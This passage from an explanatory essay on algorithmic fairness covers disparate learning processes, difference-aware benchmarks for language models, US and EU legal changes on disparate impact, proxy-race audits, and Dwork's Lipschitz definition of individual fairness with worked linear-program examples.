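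Medicine has meanwhile moved towards group-blind tools. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) reports that at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity, but that by May 2026 medical societies had removed these variables from standard tools for lung function, kidney function and cardiovascular risk, among others. The paper interprets the research as showing that either removing or adding race can reduce bias, depending on the use.

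### Training with the attribute and deciding without it

A designer might want a blind rule that also gives more equal results. The usual method is to use the protected attribute during training, for instance by penalising the model for a gap between the groups' approval rates, but to give the finished rule only the other features as input. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call this a disparate learning process.

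Lipton and colleagues compared disparate learning processes with using the attribute openly. In the open method, the decision-maker estimates each person's chance of success from all the data, including the group, and sets a separate cut-off for each group. They prove that this is the most accurate way to keep the difference or the ratio between two approval rates within a given limit. For a fixed number of acceptances from each group, accuracy is highest if the rule accepts the people with the best chances in that group. Any other rule with the same approval rates must replace someone with a better chance with someone with a worse one. A disparate learning process with those approval rates can therefore match the open method only by making the same decisions. The firm's two ways of hiring 220 people both take 20 per cent of each group, but the blind one finds 12 fewer talented people.

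The proof assumes that the decision-maker knows the true probabilities. Estimates for members of a minority may be poor when there are few records on that group, and Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical advantage may be hard to achieve in practice.

If the other features reveal the group exactly, a disparate learning process can reproduce the separate cut-offs. If they reveal it only partly, the process favours people who look like members of the disadvantaged group, and members who don't look typical can lose out. To illustrate this, the researchers simulated 2,000 job candidates. Past hiring depended only on work experience, which averaged about 5 years for women and 11 for men. Women also tended to have longer hair, which had not affected hiring. An ordinary model trained on these records was 96 per cent accurate and hired women at 26 per cent of the men's rate. A disparate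 learning process brought the rates almost level by favouring long hair, but was only 74 per cent accurate. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience, whom the company would have hired in the past, and accepted some long-haired men with too little experience.

Employers would not knowingly put hair length into a hiring model, so the researchers repeated the test with about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers simulated a biased history by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections before training. The other features, such as country and field of interest, were only weakly related to gender. Even so, 5 of the 43 applicants who lost their places when the process came into use were women, and all 5 resembled the male applicants in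 their other features. Many of those who gained places were men who resembled the women.

The disparate learning process raised the women's admission rate from 71.4 to at most 77.6 per cent of the men's. Separate cut-offs for men and women reached 78.3 per cent at the same accuracy, and about 100 per cent if accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. They also keep the order of applicants within each group, and a designer can set them so that no woman loses a place. But they are open disparate treatment, which the process was supposed to avoid.

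### Language models that treat every group alike

With language models, the correct answer can depend directly on the group. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that wrongly answered that men and women face the same military fitness requirements. They define "difference awareness" as the ability to recognise differences between groups where they matter. They reviewed 37 existing fairness tests for language models, and 32 were based on the idea that a fair model treats all groups alike.

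Their own test has eight parts with 2,000 questions each. In each part, the right answer distinguishes between groups for half the questions and does not for the other half. Four parts are about facts, such as American discrimination law. One question is which item a shop that bans headwear could refuse to let an interviewee wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the cap, because employers must make reasonable allowance for religious practice even when a ban looks neutral. The other four parts are about values, such as which groups deserve extra help to enter an occupation.

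Let c be the number of questions, out of the 1,000 that call for a distinction, on which a model picks the right group. Let w be the number, out of the other 1,000, on which it wrongly picks a group. The two scores are

DiffAware = c / 1,000 and CtxtAware = c / (c + w).

The first score falls when a model ignores real differences, and the second falls when it makes distinctions where it shouldn't. Random guessing scores one third on both.

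Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored 0.95 or more on two established fairness tests but rarely reached 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models did better on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Instructions to be unbiased, which developers use to reduce prejudice, lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. Given such instructions, a model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

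Newer models have similar difficulties. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the four parts about values on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. By default, GPT-5.6 Luna made the expected distinction in 77 per cent of the affirmative action questions that called for one, but in only 17 per cent of those about harmful stereotypes. Asking it to reconsider its answer lowered the affirmative action figure to 25 per cent, averaged over three prompts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier answer, and asked the models to decide first whether group membership was relevant. This gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 comparisons. However, GPT-5.6 Luna then judged the group relevant in 97 per cent of the affirmative action questions, although it was relevant in only half, and the model's overall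 accuracy fell from 60 to 52 per cent. Accuracy was 86 per cent when the researchers supplied the correct judgement of relevance, so the hard part seems to be recognising when a difference matters.

*DART* (2026) describes a training method that raised a small model's accuracy on these tests from 39.0 to 68.8 per cent, although gains in accuracy could come with more harmful explanations.

These scores can depend heavily on how the prompt is set out. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026), Gemma 2's DiffAware score on affirmative action ranged from 0.02 to 0.83 across 22 prompt formats. The "correct" answers about values are also open to dispute, since someone who opposes affirmative action will reject many of them. Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the parts that match their own commitments rather than average across them. The factual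 parts are stronger evidence against blindness, because whether a model gets the law right doesn't depend on one's opinion of the law.

### Where the complaint has no force

If the features mean the same in every group, a blind rule misreads nobody. Formally, this is the case when

Pr(Y = 1 | X, A) = Pr(Y = 1 | X).

All the terms in the average for finance graduates would then be equal, so averaging them would lose nothing. The invented hiring records with hair length satisfy this condition. Twelve years of experience meant the same for a woman as for a man, so adding sex to the ordinary model would not have improved its predictions. Women still got far fewer jobs, but because they had less experience, not because the model weighed it wrongly, so an objection to that result needs a different argument.

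Better features can bring a rule closer to this condition. If the firm could test talent directly, it would not need to interpret a degree. But more features are not always enough. Coots and colleagues added ten more, including waist measurement, income and family history, to the blind diabetes model, and its risk estimates were still off in ways that differed by race.

A difference in meaning may also come from the records. After Lipton and colleagues turned a quarter of the women's admissions into rejections, the same test score predicted admission less well for women than for men. A model with access to gender would have learned to score women lower. Leaving gender out would have made the model worse at predicting the altered decisions, but that loss of accuracy would not have wronged any woman. The complaint therefore holds only if Y measures what the decision is supposed to assess, such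 as talent or illness, rather than earlier prejudice.

If a bank has recorded applicants' race, it can check whether it misjudges a racial group by comparing repayment rates across races among applicants with the same score.

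## Reasons for keeping rules group-blind, and the replies

Such a check requires the bank to record applicants' race, and many people would rather it did not. Someone can accept both objections from Dwork and colleagues and still believe that a lender should not use race, or even know it.

### The moral and practical case

American lawyers use the term anticlassification for the principle that burdens and benefits should not depend on group membership. Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021), in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, quote Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote in 1995 that the state has to see people "as individuals, and not as members of racial, ethnic, or religious groups". The rival principle, antisubordination, is that policies should not deepen existing inequalities between groups. School segregation violates both principles. The University of Michigan once gave applicants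 from under-represented minorities 20 of the 100 points needed for admission, a policy that violates anticlassification but not antisubordination.

The argument that people should be judged as individuals is weaker than it looks. A model that uses race scores a Black applicant partly on how other Black applicants behaved, but a group-blind model also scores applicants on how other people behaved, in this case people with the same income and postcode. If this kind of generalising were wrong in itself, the bank could not use a scoring model at all. A defender of blindness therefore has to explain why race is different. Two good reasons are that nobody chooses their race and that governments and businesses have long used it to oppress people. These reasons count most heavily against using race to someone's disadvantage, and less clearly against using it to correct a blind algorithm that underestimated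 Black patients' cancer risks. A strict defender would forbid that correction too and accept the underestimates.

Others favour group-blind rules because of their results. Eric Holder, as US attorney general, warned that basing sentences on unchangeable characteristics could worsen unjust disparities in criminal justice. This argument depends on facts that vary from case to case. Risk tools that ignore gender, for example, overestimate how likely women are to reoffend, so a court that relies on one may detain more women.

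Blindness is also easy to check from the list of inputs, whereas checking for equal results takes data on the groups and a view about which gaps matter. Nyarko and colleagues are sympathetic to using protected attributes, but they concede that abandoning the norm of blindness could allow deliberate discrimination. They suggest keeping blindness as the default and requiring strong evidence for any departure. Critics can reply that the check establishes very little, since the bank whose model learned race from a hundred shopping habits would pass. But it would still catch a lender who openly marks down Black applicants.

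People may also distrust whoever would hold the data. A bank that records race could leak it, sell it or use it to turn customers away. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect only the data they need for a stated purpose. Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* that developers should start by training on every potentially relevant variable, including sensitive ones, because leaving some out can hide unfairness between subgroups. This is compatible with that requirement if detecting unfairness is a stated purpose, but that will not reassure a customer who doubts that the bank would use the data only for that purpose.

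### Fairness in the choice of inputs

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' idea of process fairness adds another reason for blindness. Using some characteristics may be unfair whatever the decision turns out to be. If D is the set of people surveyed and Dₛ is the set who consider input s fair to use, a model with inputs 1 to k scores

|D₁ ∩ D₂ ∩ … ∩ Dₖ| / |D|.

If 80 of 100 people accept the use of income and 70 accept the use of postcode, a model that uses both will score between 0.5 and 0.7. Adding an input can never raise this score, so the measure favours models that use little information about people.

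*Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) sets out two variants of the measure. One depends on whether people consider an input fair if it makes the model more accurate, and the other on whether they consider it fair even if it widens a gap between groups. In the survey about predicting reoffending, the share of respondents who accepted race as an input rose from 21 to 42 per cent if they supposed it made the model more accurate, and the share who accepted gender rose from 26 to 55 per cent. At least a fifth of respondents therefore had no absolute objection to using race.

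*Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) criticises the approach for ignoring how a model reaches its decisions and for depending on subjective opinion. Under a rival definition, a process is fair if the model applies similar logic to similar people in both groups. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) describes models that meet this definition even though they use inherently unfair features. The rival definition doesn't quite answer the original point, because someone who thinks an employer should not ask about pregnancy would still object if the employer applied the same logic to every answer. The dependence on opinion is the more serious problem, because a prejudiced public might approve of prejudiced inputs.

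### How firmly people hold the principle

Nyarko and colleagues tested whether people still support blind algorithms after learning that blindness can hurt disadvantaged groups. In 2020 they surveyed 1,009 Americans, representative by sex, age and ethnicity, followed by 209 computer scientists and 249 practising lawyers. Participants read about judges deciding whether to jail defendants until trial, and about a proposal to use an algorithm to assess the risk of releasing them. Half considered whether the algorithm should take account of race, and half whether it should take account of gender.

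With no further information, 90 per cent of the general sample preferred a race-blind tool, and 76 per cent strongly preferred it. A gender-blind tool was preferred by 65 per cent. Other participants first read a short argument against blindness. Those in the race version read that police often arrest Black men for minor offences but let white men go, so three earlier arrests are a weaker sign of danger in a Black man than in a white man, and a race-blind tool will therefore overestimate the risk that Black defendants pose. Those in the gender version read a similar argument based on women's lower rates of violent crime.

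The researchers scored answers from −3 (strongly prefer the blind tool) to 3 (strongly prefer the tool that uses the attribute). Among people who had not read the argument, the average for race was about −2.2, judging by the percentages. Among those who had read it, the averages for race and gender were both close to zero, with no detectable preference for either tool. Lawyers and computer scientists shifted by similar amounts.

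A larger group saw numbers instead of an argument. The blind tool released half of all defendants, while the alternative released between 30 and 70 per cent of Black or female defendants, depending on the version. Support for the alternative rose with the share it released. When it released fewer Black defendants than the blind tool, people answered almost exactly as they did with no information, which suggests that most had assumed using race would hurt Black defendants.

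Nyarko and colleagues conclude that many people value blindness as a means to fair outcomes rather than as an absolute principle. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that many people's support for blindness is conditional. The argument about arrests implied that using race would make the tool both more accurate and more lenient toward Black defendants. Many of those who preferred the race-specific tool said it would predict better, and almost nobody clearly mentioned the higher release rate. None of the versions with numbers raised support for using race as much as the argument did. People may therefore have been thinking more about accuracy than about outcomes for a group. In an earlier survey by Harrison and colleagues, which the paper cites, people generally preferred a race-blind algorithm even when it led to unequal outcomes.

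The key comparisons also had small samples, roughly 60 people for each combination of attribute and information, and the shift for gender was barely significant (p = 0.048). Participants read the case against blindness but no reply to it.

No survey could settle which reasons are right. Someone who changes their mind after two paragraphs may have noticed a mistake or may have given up a sound view too easily. Someone can also hold a real principle and think that enough harm outweighs it.

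### When the correction counts as discrimination

Most methods of reducing bias need the protected attribute or a proxy for it. Xiang (2021), in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, warns that American courts might accept a biased algorithm because it is group-blind and reject a corrected one because the correction uses race.

When a government uses race, courts apply "strict scrutiny", which requires a compelling purpose and a policy narrowly tailored to it. Race-conscious university admissions were for years the main policy to pass this test, until the Supreme Court ruled them unlawful in 2023. Courts apply a less demanding test to gender. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a sentencing tool could use gender to improve its accuracy without violating due process, but it did not decide whether this violated the constitutional guarantee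 of equal protection.

The closest Supreme Court case on correcting a bias is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion test and discarded the results after finding that no Black candidate had scored high enough for promotion. The firefighters who would have been promoted sued. The Court sided with them because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that keeping the results would have been illegal. A bank that notices a racial gap and adjusts its model could face a similar claim.

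Nyarko and colleagues think a developer could avoid this by using old records, before anyone applies, to compare a blind model with one that uses the protected attribute, and choosing the second only if it benefits the protected group. Nobody would then lose a promotion they had already earned. They admit that the law on this remains unclear.

In August 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed a rule that would have explicitly favoured blind algorithms. A landlord or lender could have defeated a disparate impact claim by listing the model's inputs and showing that none was a substitute or close proxy for a protected characteristic. They would also have had to show that the model predicted credit risk or something similar. The bank with a hundred shopping habits might well have qualified, since no single habit reveals much about race. Xiang adds that the prediction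 requirement means little without a minimum level of accuracy. HUD dropped the provision from its final rule in September 2020, writing that it was "premature at this time to more directly address algorithms".

According to Xiang, legal uncertainty also discourages practitioners from measuring bias, because they fear that using protected attributes will expose their companies to liability.

### The law in late 2026

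American credit regulation has since moved close to fairness through unawareness. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for disparate impact. The test had been in the regulation since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change. The official text on the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate impact liability. The bureau also barred lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special-purpose credit programmes, which serve disadvantaged borrowers.

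The changes took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Under the new regulation, a lender is not liable merely because a blind model produces a racial gap, but it may not reserve a special credit programme for the disadvantaged group. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the changes on 29 October. This was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

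Other federal agencies have moved in the same direction. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact provisions from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers recipients of federal funds, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. HUD proposed removing its disparate impact regulations for housing in the Federal Register (2026).

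However, disparate impact liability in housing does not depend on those regulations. Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) points out that courts recognise it under the Fair Housing Act itself, as the Supreme Court did in 2015. Employment law also covers disparate impact. States such as California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have strict state rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. Since the Fair Housing Act applies to home loans, a mortgage lender could still face a disparate impact claim under housing law over a model that the CFPB would not challenge under credit law.

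The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination. Ceccon and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify how to do this or how much effort is enough. Looking for ethnic bias usually requires data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. Article 10(5) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for these providers. They may process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not suffice, subject to safeguards that include deleting it afterwards. The exception does not cover using someone's ethnicity to decide their application.

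### Auditing by guesswork

American lenders must record race for mortgages but generally may not do so for other loans. When regulators examined car loans in the 2010s, they had to guess who belonged to which group. They usually relied on the standard method based on surname and location, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. For someone with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is proportional to

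P(r | s) · P(g | r),

which is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, multiplied by the share of the group who live in the area. Suppose 60 per cent of people with a certain surname are Black and 40 per cent are white, and an area is home to 1 in 10,000 Black Americans and 3 in 10,000 white Americans. The two weights are 0.6 × 1 and 0.4 × 3, so someone there with that surname has a one in three chance of being Black.

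Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, worked out what happens when an auditor treats such guesses as facts. Each guessed group includes people who really belong to another, so its average is a mixture of the true averages. Take the bank that approved 60 per cent of its 600 white applicants and 40 per cent of its 400 Black applicants. Suppose the auditor mistakes 120 white applicants for Black and 120 Black applicants for white, and that these mistakes have nothing to do with the bank's decisions. The approval rate in the guessed Black group will be

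(280 × 0.4 + 120 × 0.6) / 400 = 46 per cent,

and in the guessed white group it will be 56 per cent. The gap has halved. The ratio of the two rates has risen from 0.67 to 0.82, so the bank now passes the 80 per cent rule, although the auditor guessed correctly for 76 per cent of the applicants. Xin and colleagues prove that mixing cannot increase the overall spread between groups if the mistakes balance like this for every pair of groups.

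Real mistakes can have the opposite effect. The researchers linked the records of about 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had reported their own race, to the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same postal area. They then guessed each voter's race from first name, surname and location, mislabelling about 140,000 Black voters as white and 82,000 white voters as Black. By self-reported race, premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters. Mixing the two groups would by itself have reduced this gap to $1.71, but the gap between the guessed groups was $3.42. After adjustment for age, gender and local economic conditions, the gap was $2.27 by guessed race and $1.74 by self-reported race.

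The likely reason is that the method tends to assign people to the group that predominates where they live. It may label white residents of mostly Black areas, who pay higher premiums, as "Black", and Black residents of mostly white areas, who pay less, as "white". The guessed groups therefore differ more by neighbourhood than the real ones do. Premiums in this data varied only by area, age and gender, so the distortion may be smaller where prices also reflect personal details such as driving history.

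An auditor who can only guess people's group membership may not know whether the guesses make the gap between groups look too large or too small. Kallus and colleagues (discussed by Xin and colleagues) showed that such data generally narrow the true gap only to a range.

A bank that equalises results between guessed groups may leave the real groups unequal. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a counterexample, adapted here to loans. Two groups have 500 applicants each. The bank mistakenly places 100 members of the first group in the second and guesses everyone else's group correctly, so its guesses are 90 per cent accurate. It then approves half of each guessed group, 200 of 400 and 300 of 600, which gives the guessed groups perfect statistical parity. The 100 misplaced people all have high scores, so all of them get loans.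 The true approval rates are 60 per cent in the first group (300 of 500) and 40 per cent in the second (200 of 500).

In a second counterexample, a rule that achieves parity when it receives people's real group loses it when it receives the guess instead.

### Deciding, training and auditing

People who argue about "using race" often conflate three practices. A bank could include race as an input to the model that decides each application. It could use race to build the model and then decide without it, as in a disparate learning process. Or it could leave race out of both steps and use it only to audit the results.

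The moral principle applies most directly to decisions. When an auditor compares approval rates across racial groups, no applicant gains or loses a loan because of their race. Training is harder to classify, because the developer may have chosen the finished model for its effect on racial groups. According to Generali Lince and colleagues, the most accurate rule that achieves statistical parity without receiving the attribute implicitly infers it from other features. Anyone who objects to deciding by race has reason to object to such a rule too.

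Auditing also leaves the model easy to inspect, because race is still not one of its inputs. In the United States, the legal risk arises mainly when the bank acts on the audit's findings, as New Haven did.

Distrust of the data holder is the strongest reason against audits, because an auditor has to know applicants' race. But the auditor need not work for the bank. Xin and colleagues point to British government work on trusted third parties, which could hold demographic data and test a company's decisions without telling the company anyone's race.

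## How individual fairness is defined and computed

A trusted third party of this kind would test a company's decisions after the company made them. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, a trusted party that holds the data classifies people itself, under a condition that limits how differently it may treat any two of them.

### The Lipschitz condition

The definition starts with a set of individuals and a set of outcomes, such as "approve" and "refuse". A rule M gives each individual x a probability for every outcome, and M(x) is the list of these probabilities. If x has a 0.9 probability of approval, the bank decides by a random draw that comes out as "approve" nine times in ten.

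The similarity metric d gives each pair of people x and y a distance d(x, y) for a specific task. Distances are never negative, they are the same in both directions, and everyone is at distance 0 from themselves. Two different people can also be at distance 0 if they do not differ in any way that matters for the decision. A true metric must also satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that the distance from x to y is never greater than the distance from x to a third person z plus the distance from z to y. Dwork and colleagues use this property in some proofs, but the definition of individual fairness does not require it.

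A second distance, D, measures how far apart two lists of probabilities are. The rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition if, for every pair of people,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives an example from college admissions. Two applicants from the same high school have similar grades and test scores, but one has a less wealthy family. The metric ignores family wealth, so the distance between them is 0.01. An algorithm gives the wealthier applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the other a 0.7 chance. This difference of 0.2 is twenty times what the condition allows.

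The condition limits how differently a rule may treat two people, but it never requires the rule to treat dissimilar people differently. Any rule that gives everyone the same chances therefore satisfies it, including one that rejects every applicant. Fleisher uses that case to argue that the condition cannot be a complete definition of fairness.

The metric also doesn't determine who should get better outcomes. If it measures how similar people are in creditworthiness, one lender can use it to advertise to people with good credit, and another to people with poor credit. Many rules will usually satisfy the fairness condition, and the decision-maker chooses among them based on its own interests.

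### Why the rule needs chance

Without randomness, the condition would rule out almost every useful decision rule. A deterministic rule gives each person a probability of 0 or 1, so two people's chances of approval are either equal or differ by 1. If the distance between two people is less than 1, they must therefore get the same decision. Suppose applicants have credit scores from 500 to 800, with someone at every score, and each point of difference counts as a distance of 0.01. Applicants with 649 and 650 points must get the same decision, and so must every other pair one point apart, so the bank has to approve everyone or refuse everyone.

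A random cut-off avoids this. If the bank picks its cut-off uniformly at random between 600 and 700, an applicant with 649 points has a 49 per cent chance of approval and one with 650 has a 50 per cent chance. Each extra point raises the probability of approval by 0.01, which is what the metric allows.

Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, found that fixed cut-offs remain a problem when people can pay to improve their scores, for instance by taking a course. Applicants just within reach of the cut-off pay and get in, while those slightly further away give up. Under mild assumptions, any fixed cut-off that separates applicants violates individual fairness. A random cut-off satisfies it if the probability is spread thinly enough over the possible values.

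The Lipschitz condition applies to applicants' chances of approval, so two applicants with the same chance can still get opposite decisions. How often this happens depends on how the bank draws its random cut-offs. If it draws a separate cut-off for each applicant, two people with a 50 per cent chance will get different decisions half the time. If it draws one cut-off for everybody, they will always get the same decision, and nobody will lose out to a person with a lower score. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, prove that a single shared cut-off perfectly preserves fairness in this stricter sense, which compares decisions rather than chances. But the number of approvals becomes unpredictable, since many more people qualify at a cut-off of 610 than at 690.

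Wu and colleagues also mention two general objections to random decisions. Someone who can keep trying will eventually get the result they want, and the same person may receive different treatment on different occasions.

Some research funders already allocate grants partly by chance. They usually fund the best proposals, reject the weakest and give those in the middle equal odds. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, point out that the odds still change abruptly at the top and bottom of the middle group. Using reviews from two machine learning conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation, they found that a one-point change in a single review could change an applicant's probability of selection by more than 0.3 under existing designs.

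They propose a lottery in which the chance of selection rises linearly with the applicant's score until it reaches 1. In their example, four candidates compete for two awards, and each additional 0.1 in score raises the probability of selection by 0.2. Candidates with scores of 0.4 and 0.7 have chances of 0.2 and 0.8, the weakest candidate has no chance, and the strongest is certain to win. Bairaktari and colleagues, whom they cite, had already proved that this is the best way to select a fixed number of people under individual fairness if the metric is proportional to the difference in scores.

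### Two ways to compare chances

Dwork and colleagues offer two versions of D. If P and Q are two people's lists of probabilities, the total variation distance is half the sum of the differences over all outcomes o:

D_tv(P, Q) = ½ Σₒ |P(o) − Q(o)|.

For a yes-or-no decision, the total variation distance between two people's outcome distributions is the difference between their chances of approval. This difference is never more than 1, so the fairness condition doesn't constrain pairs whose distance under the similarity metric is 1 or more. The designer therefore has to scale the metric so that very different people are close to 1 apart.

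The relative ℓ∞ distance uses ratios instead:

D_∞(P, Q) = maxₒ |ln(P(o) / Q(o))|.

The two versions can give very different results for rare outcomes. Suppose one visitor to a website has a 1 per cent chance of seeing an advertisement for a good credit card, and another has a 0.1 per cent chance. The total variation distance is 0.009, but the relative distance is ln 10, or about 2.3, because one chance is ten times the other. If the metric places the visitors 0.01 apart, the rule passes under total variation but fails badly under the relative distance.

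The relative distance has no upper limit, so the metric can use any scale. At distance 3, one person's chance of an outcome can be up to about 20 times another's. The relative distance is also stricter than total variation, which is never larger. If an outcome is possible for one person, the rule must give everyone at a finite distance from that person some chance of it.

### Fairness as a linear program

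The decision-maker's interests enter through a loss function L(x, o), the cost to them of giving outcome o to person x. If M(o | x) is the probability that x receives o, and there are n people, the task is to

minimise (1/n) Σₓ Σₒ M(o | x) · L(x, o)

subject to D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair, with each person's probabilities at least 0 and adding up to 1.

This optimisation problem is a linear program, meaning that the quantity to minimise and the constraints are all linear in the unknowns. Standard software solves linear programs efficiently. With total variation and a yes-or-no decision, each pair contributes two constraints, pₓ − p_y ≤ d(x, y) and p_y − pₓ ≤ d(x, y), where pₓ is x's chance of acceptance. With the relative distance, the constraints are M(o | x) ≤ e^(d(x, y)) · M(o | y), which are also linear because the metric is known in advance.

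For example, suppose a vendor wants to accept x and reject y and z. The metric puts x and y 0.1 apart, and z at distance 1 from both. Wrongly rejecting x costs the vendor 2, and wrongly accepting y or z costs 1, so the total expected loss is

2(1 − pₓ) + p_y + p_z.

Under total variation, z's distance of 1 imposes no constraint, so the vendor rejects z. The acceptance probabilities of x and y can differ by at most 0.1, so the lowest possible p_y is pₓ − 0.1 (when pₓ is at least 0.1). Substituting this gives a loss of 1.9 − pₓ, which is lowest when pₓ = 1. The vendor therefore minimizes loss by accepting x with probability 1, y with probability 0.9 and z with probability 0.

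| Rule | x | y | z | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness condition | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total variation, no randomness | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total variation | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Relative distance | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 1.51 |

The vendor did not want y, but because y resembles x, y has a 90 per cent chance of acceptance. If wrongly rejecting x cost only 0.5, the optimum would instead give x a 10 per cent chance and reject y and z. The metric limits the gap between the chances of x and y, while the vendor's costs determine whether both chances are high or low.

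The last row of the table uses the same distances with the relative version of D. The distance of 1 to z still matters, because it means that no one's chance of acceptance or rejection can be more than e (about 2.7) times another's. If x were certain to be accepted, the vendor would have to accept everyone, since x's chance of rejection would be zero and any multiple of zero is zero. A designer who switches from one version of D to the other also has to rescale the metric.

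The program grows quickly with the number of people. For a yes-or-no decision, 10,000 applicants form about 50 million pairs and require about 100 million constraints. Liu and Qiu (2026), in *A Graph-Based Framework for Extending Metric Differential Privacy Mechanisms*, describe the same difficulty in programs of this type that disguise people's locations. If there are as many outcomes as inputs, the number of probabilities grows with the square of the number of inputs, and the number of constraints can grow with the cube. Methods that split the problem into parts have handled about 1,000 locations. Solving it for a small sample and extending the solution to the rest has worked for 40,000 to 130,000 locations.

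A solution also covers only the people in the program. A bank needs a rule for next month's applicants, and Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, show that perfect fairness in a sample does not generally carry over to the population it came from. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are even tasks where a simple, fair and accurate rule exists, but any efficient method that insists on perfect fairness will do little better than guessing. They therefore allow a small margin γ and let the condition fail for a small share α of pairs:

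Pr(|pₓ − p_y| > d(x, y) + γ) ≤ α.

This weaker guarantee carries over from a large enough sample, but it can leave individuals unprotected. In a population of 10,000, setting α = 0.01 allows violations in about 500,000 pairs, which is enough for a rule to mistreat 50 people relative to everyone else.

### The advertising network and the vendor

The paper's advertising example comes from a Wall Street Journal report, *On the Web's Cutting Edge, Anonymity in Name Only*. According to the report, Capital One's tracking company, x+1, had worked out from a single click that one visitor to a website was a young parent in Colorado Springs who lived on about $50,000 a year and rented children's videos. The company sorted people into 66 groups, such as "White Picket Fences" for people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a median household income just over $50,000. Capital One replied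 that it only suggested products and that visitors could easily explore all the others, Fox News reported.

In the paper's version, the 66 groups are the outcomes. The bank, as the untrusted vendor, expresses its interests as a loss function. The network, as the trusted data owner, solves the linear program, draws a group for each visitor and tells the bank only the result.

This arrangement works because the Lipschitz condition still holds after any later processing of the outcome. Suppose two visitors' distributions over the groups are within 0.1 of each other in total variation. However the vendor assigns advertisements to the groups, even at random, the visitors' distributions over advertisements will also be within 0.1. The vendor cannot increase the difference because it cannot tell the two visitors apart when they are assigned to the same group.

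The arrangement works only if the vendor has no other information about the visitors. If it recognises them from an earlier visit, or asks for a postcode before showing its offers, it can restore the distinctions the network removed. The network must also be trustworthy, which may be hard to ensure because it earns its money from vendors.

Individually fair advertisers can also produce unfair results when they compete for the same space, as Dwork and Ilvento (2018) prove in *Fairness Under Composition*. Suppose an employer bids for the attention of two equally qualified people with probability 0.8 each. A seller of household goods bids for the first with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.25, which is fair because the two people differ by 0.5 as shoppers. If the seller wins whenever both bid, the first person sees the job advertisement with probability 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and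 the second with probability 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

Dwork and Ilvento propose a simple remedy, in which the system picks an advertiser at random and then runs only that advertiser's rule. With even odds, both people would see the job advertisement with probability 0.4. Commercial advertising systems are more like auctions, where the highest bid wins, and *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020) describes such auctions as fundamentally incompatible with individual fairness. If one advertiser bids $1.01 for the first person and $1.00 for the second, and a rival does the reverse, the two people will always see different advertisements because of a one-cent difference in bids.

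Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose one. If the vendor chose it, the vendor could declare two groups to be far apart and then treat them as differently as it liked. Within the fairness condition, the vendor can pursue any aim. Dwork and colleagues also want the metric to be public and open to revision. Dwork called this a "sunshine" approach in Quanta Magazine's *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016), and said that people should have the right to argue about the metric and influence how it develops. Making the metric public does not settle how to find a good one, which Dwork regards as harder than the problems in differential privacy.

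### Proxies and reverse tokenism

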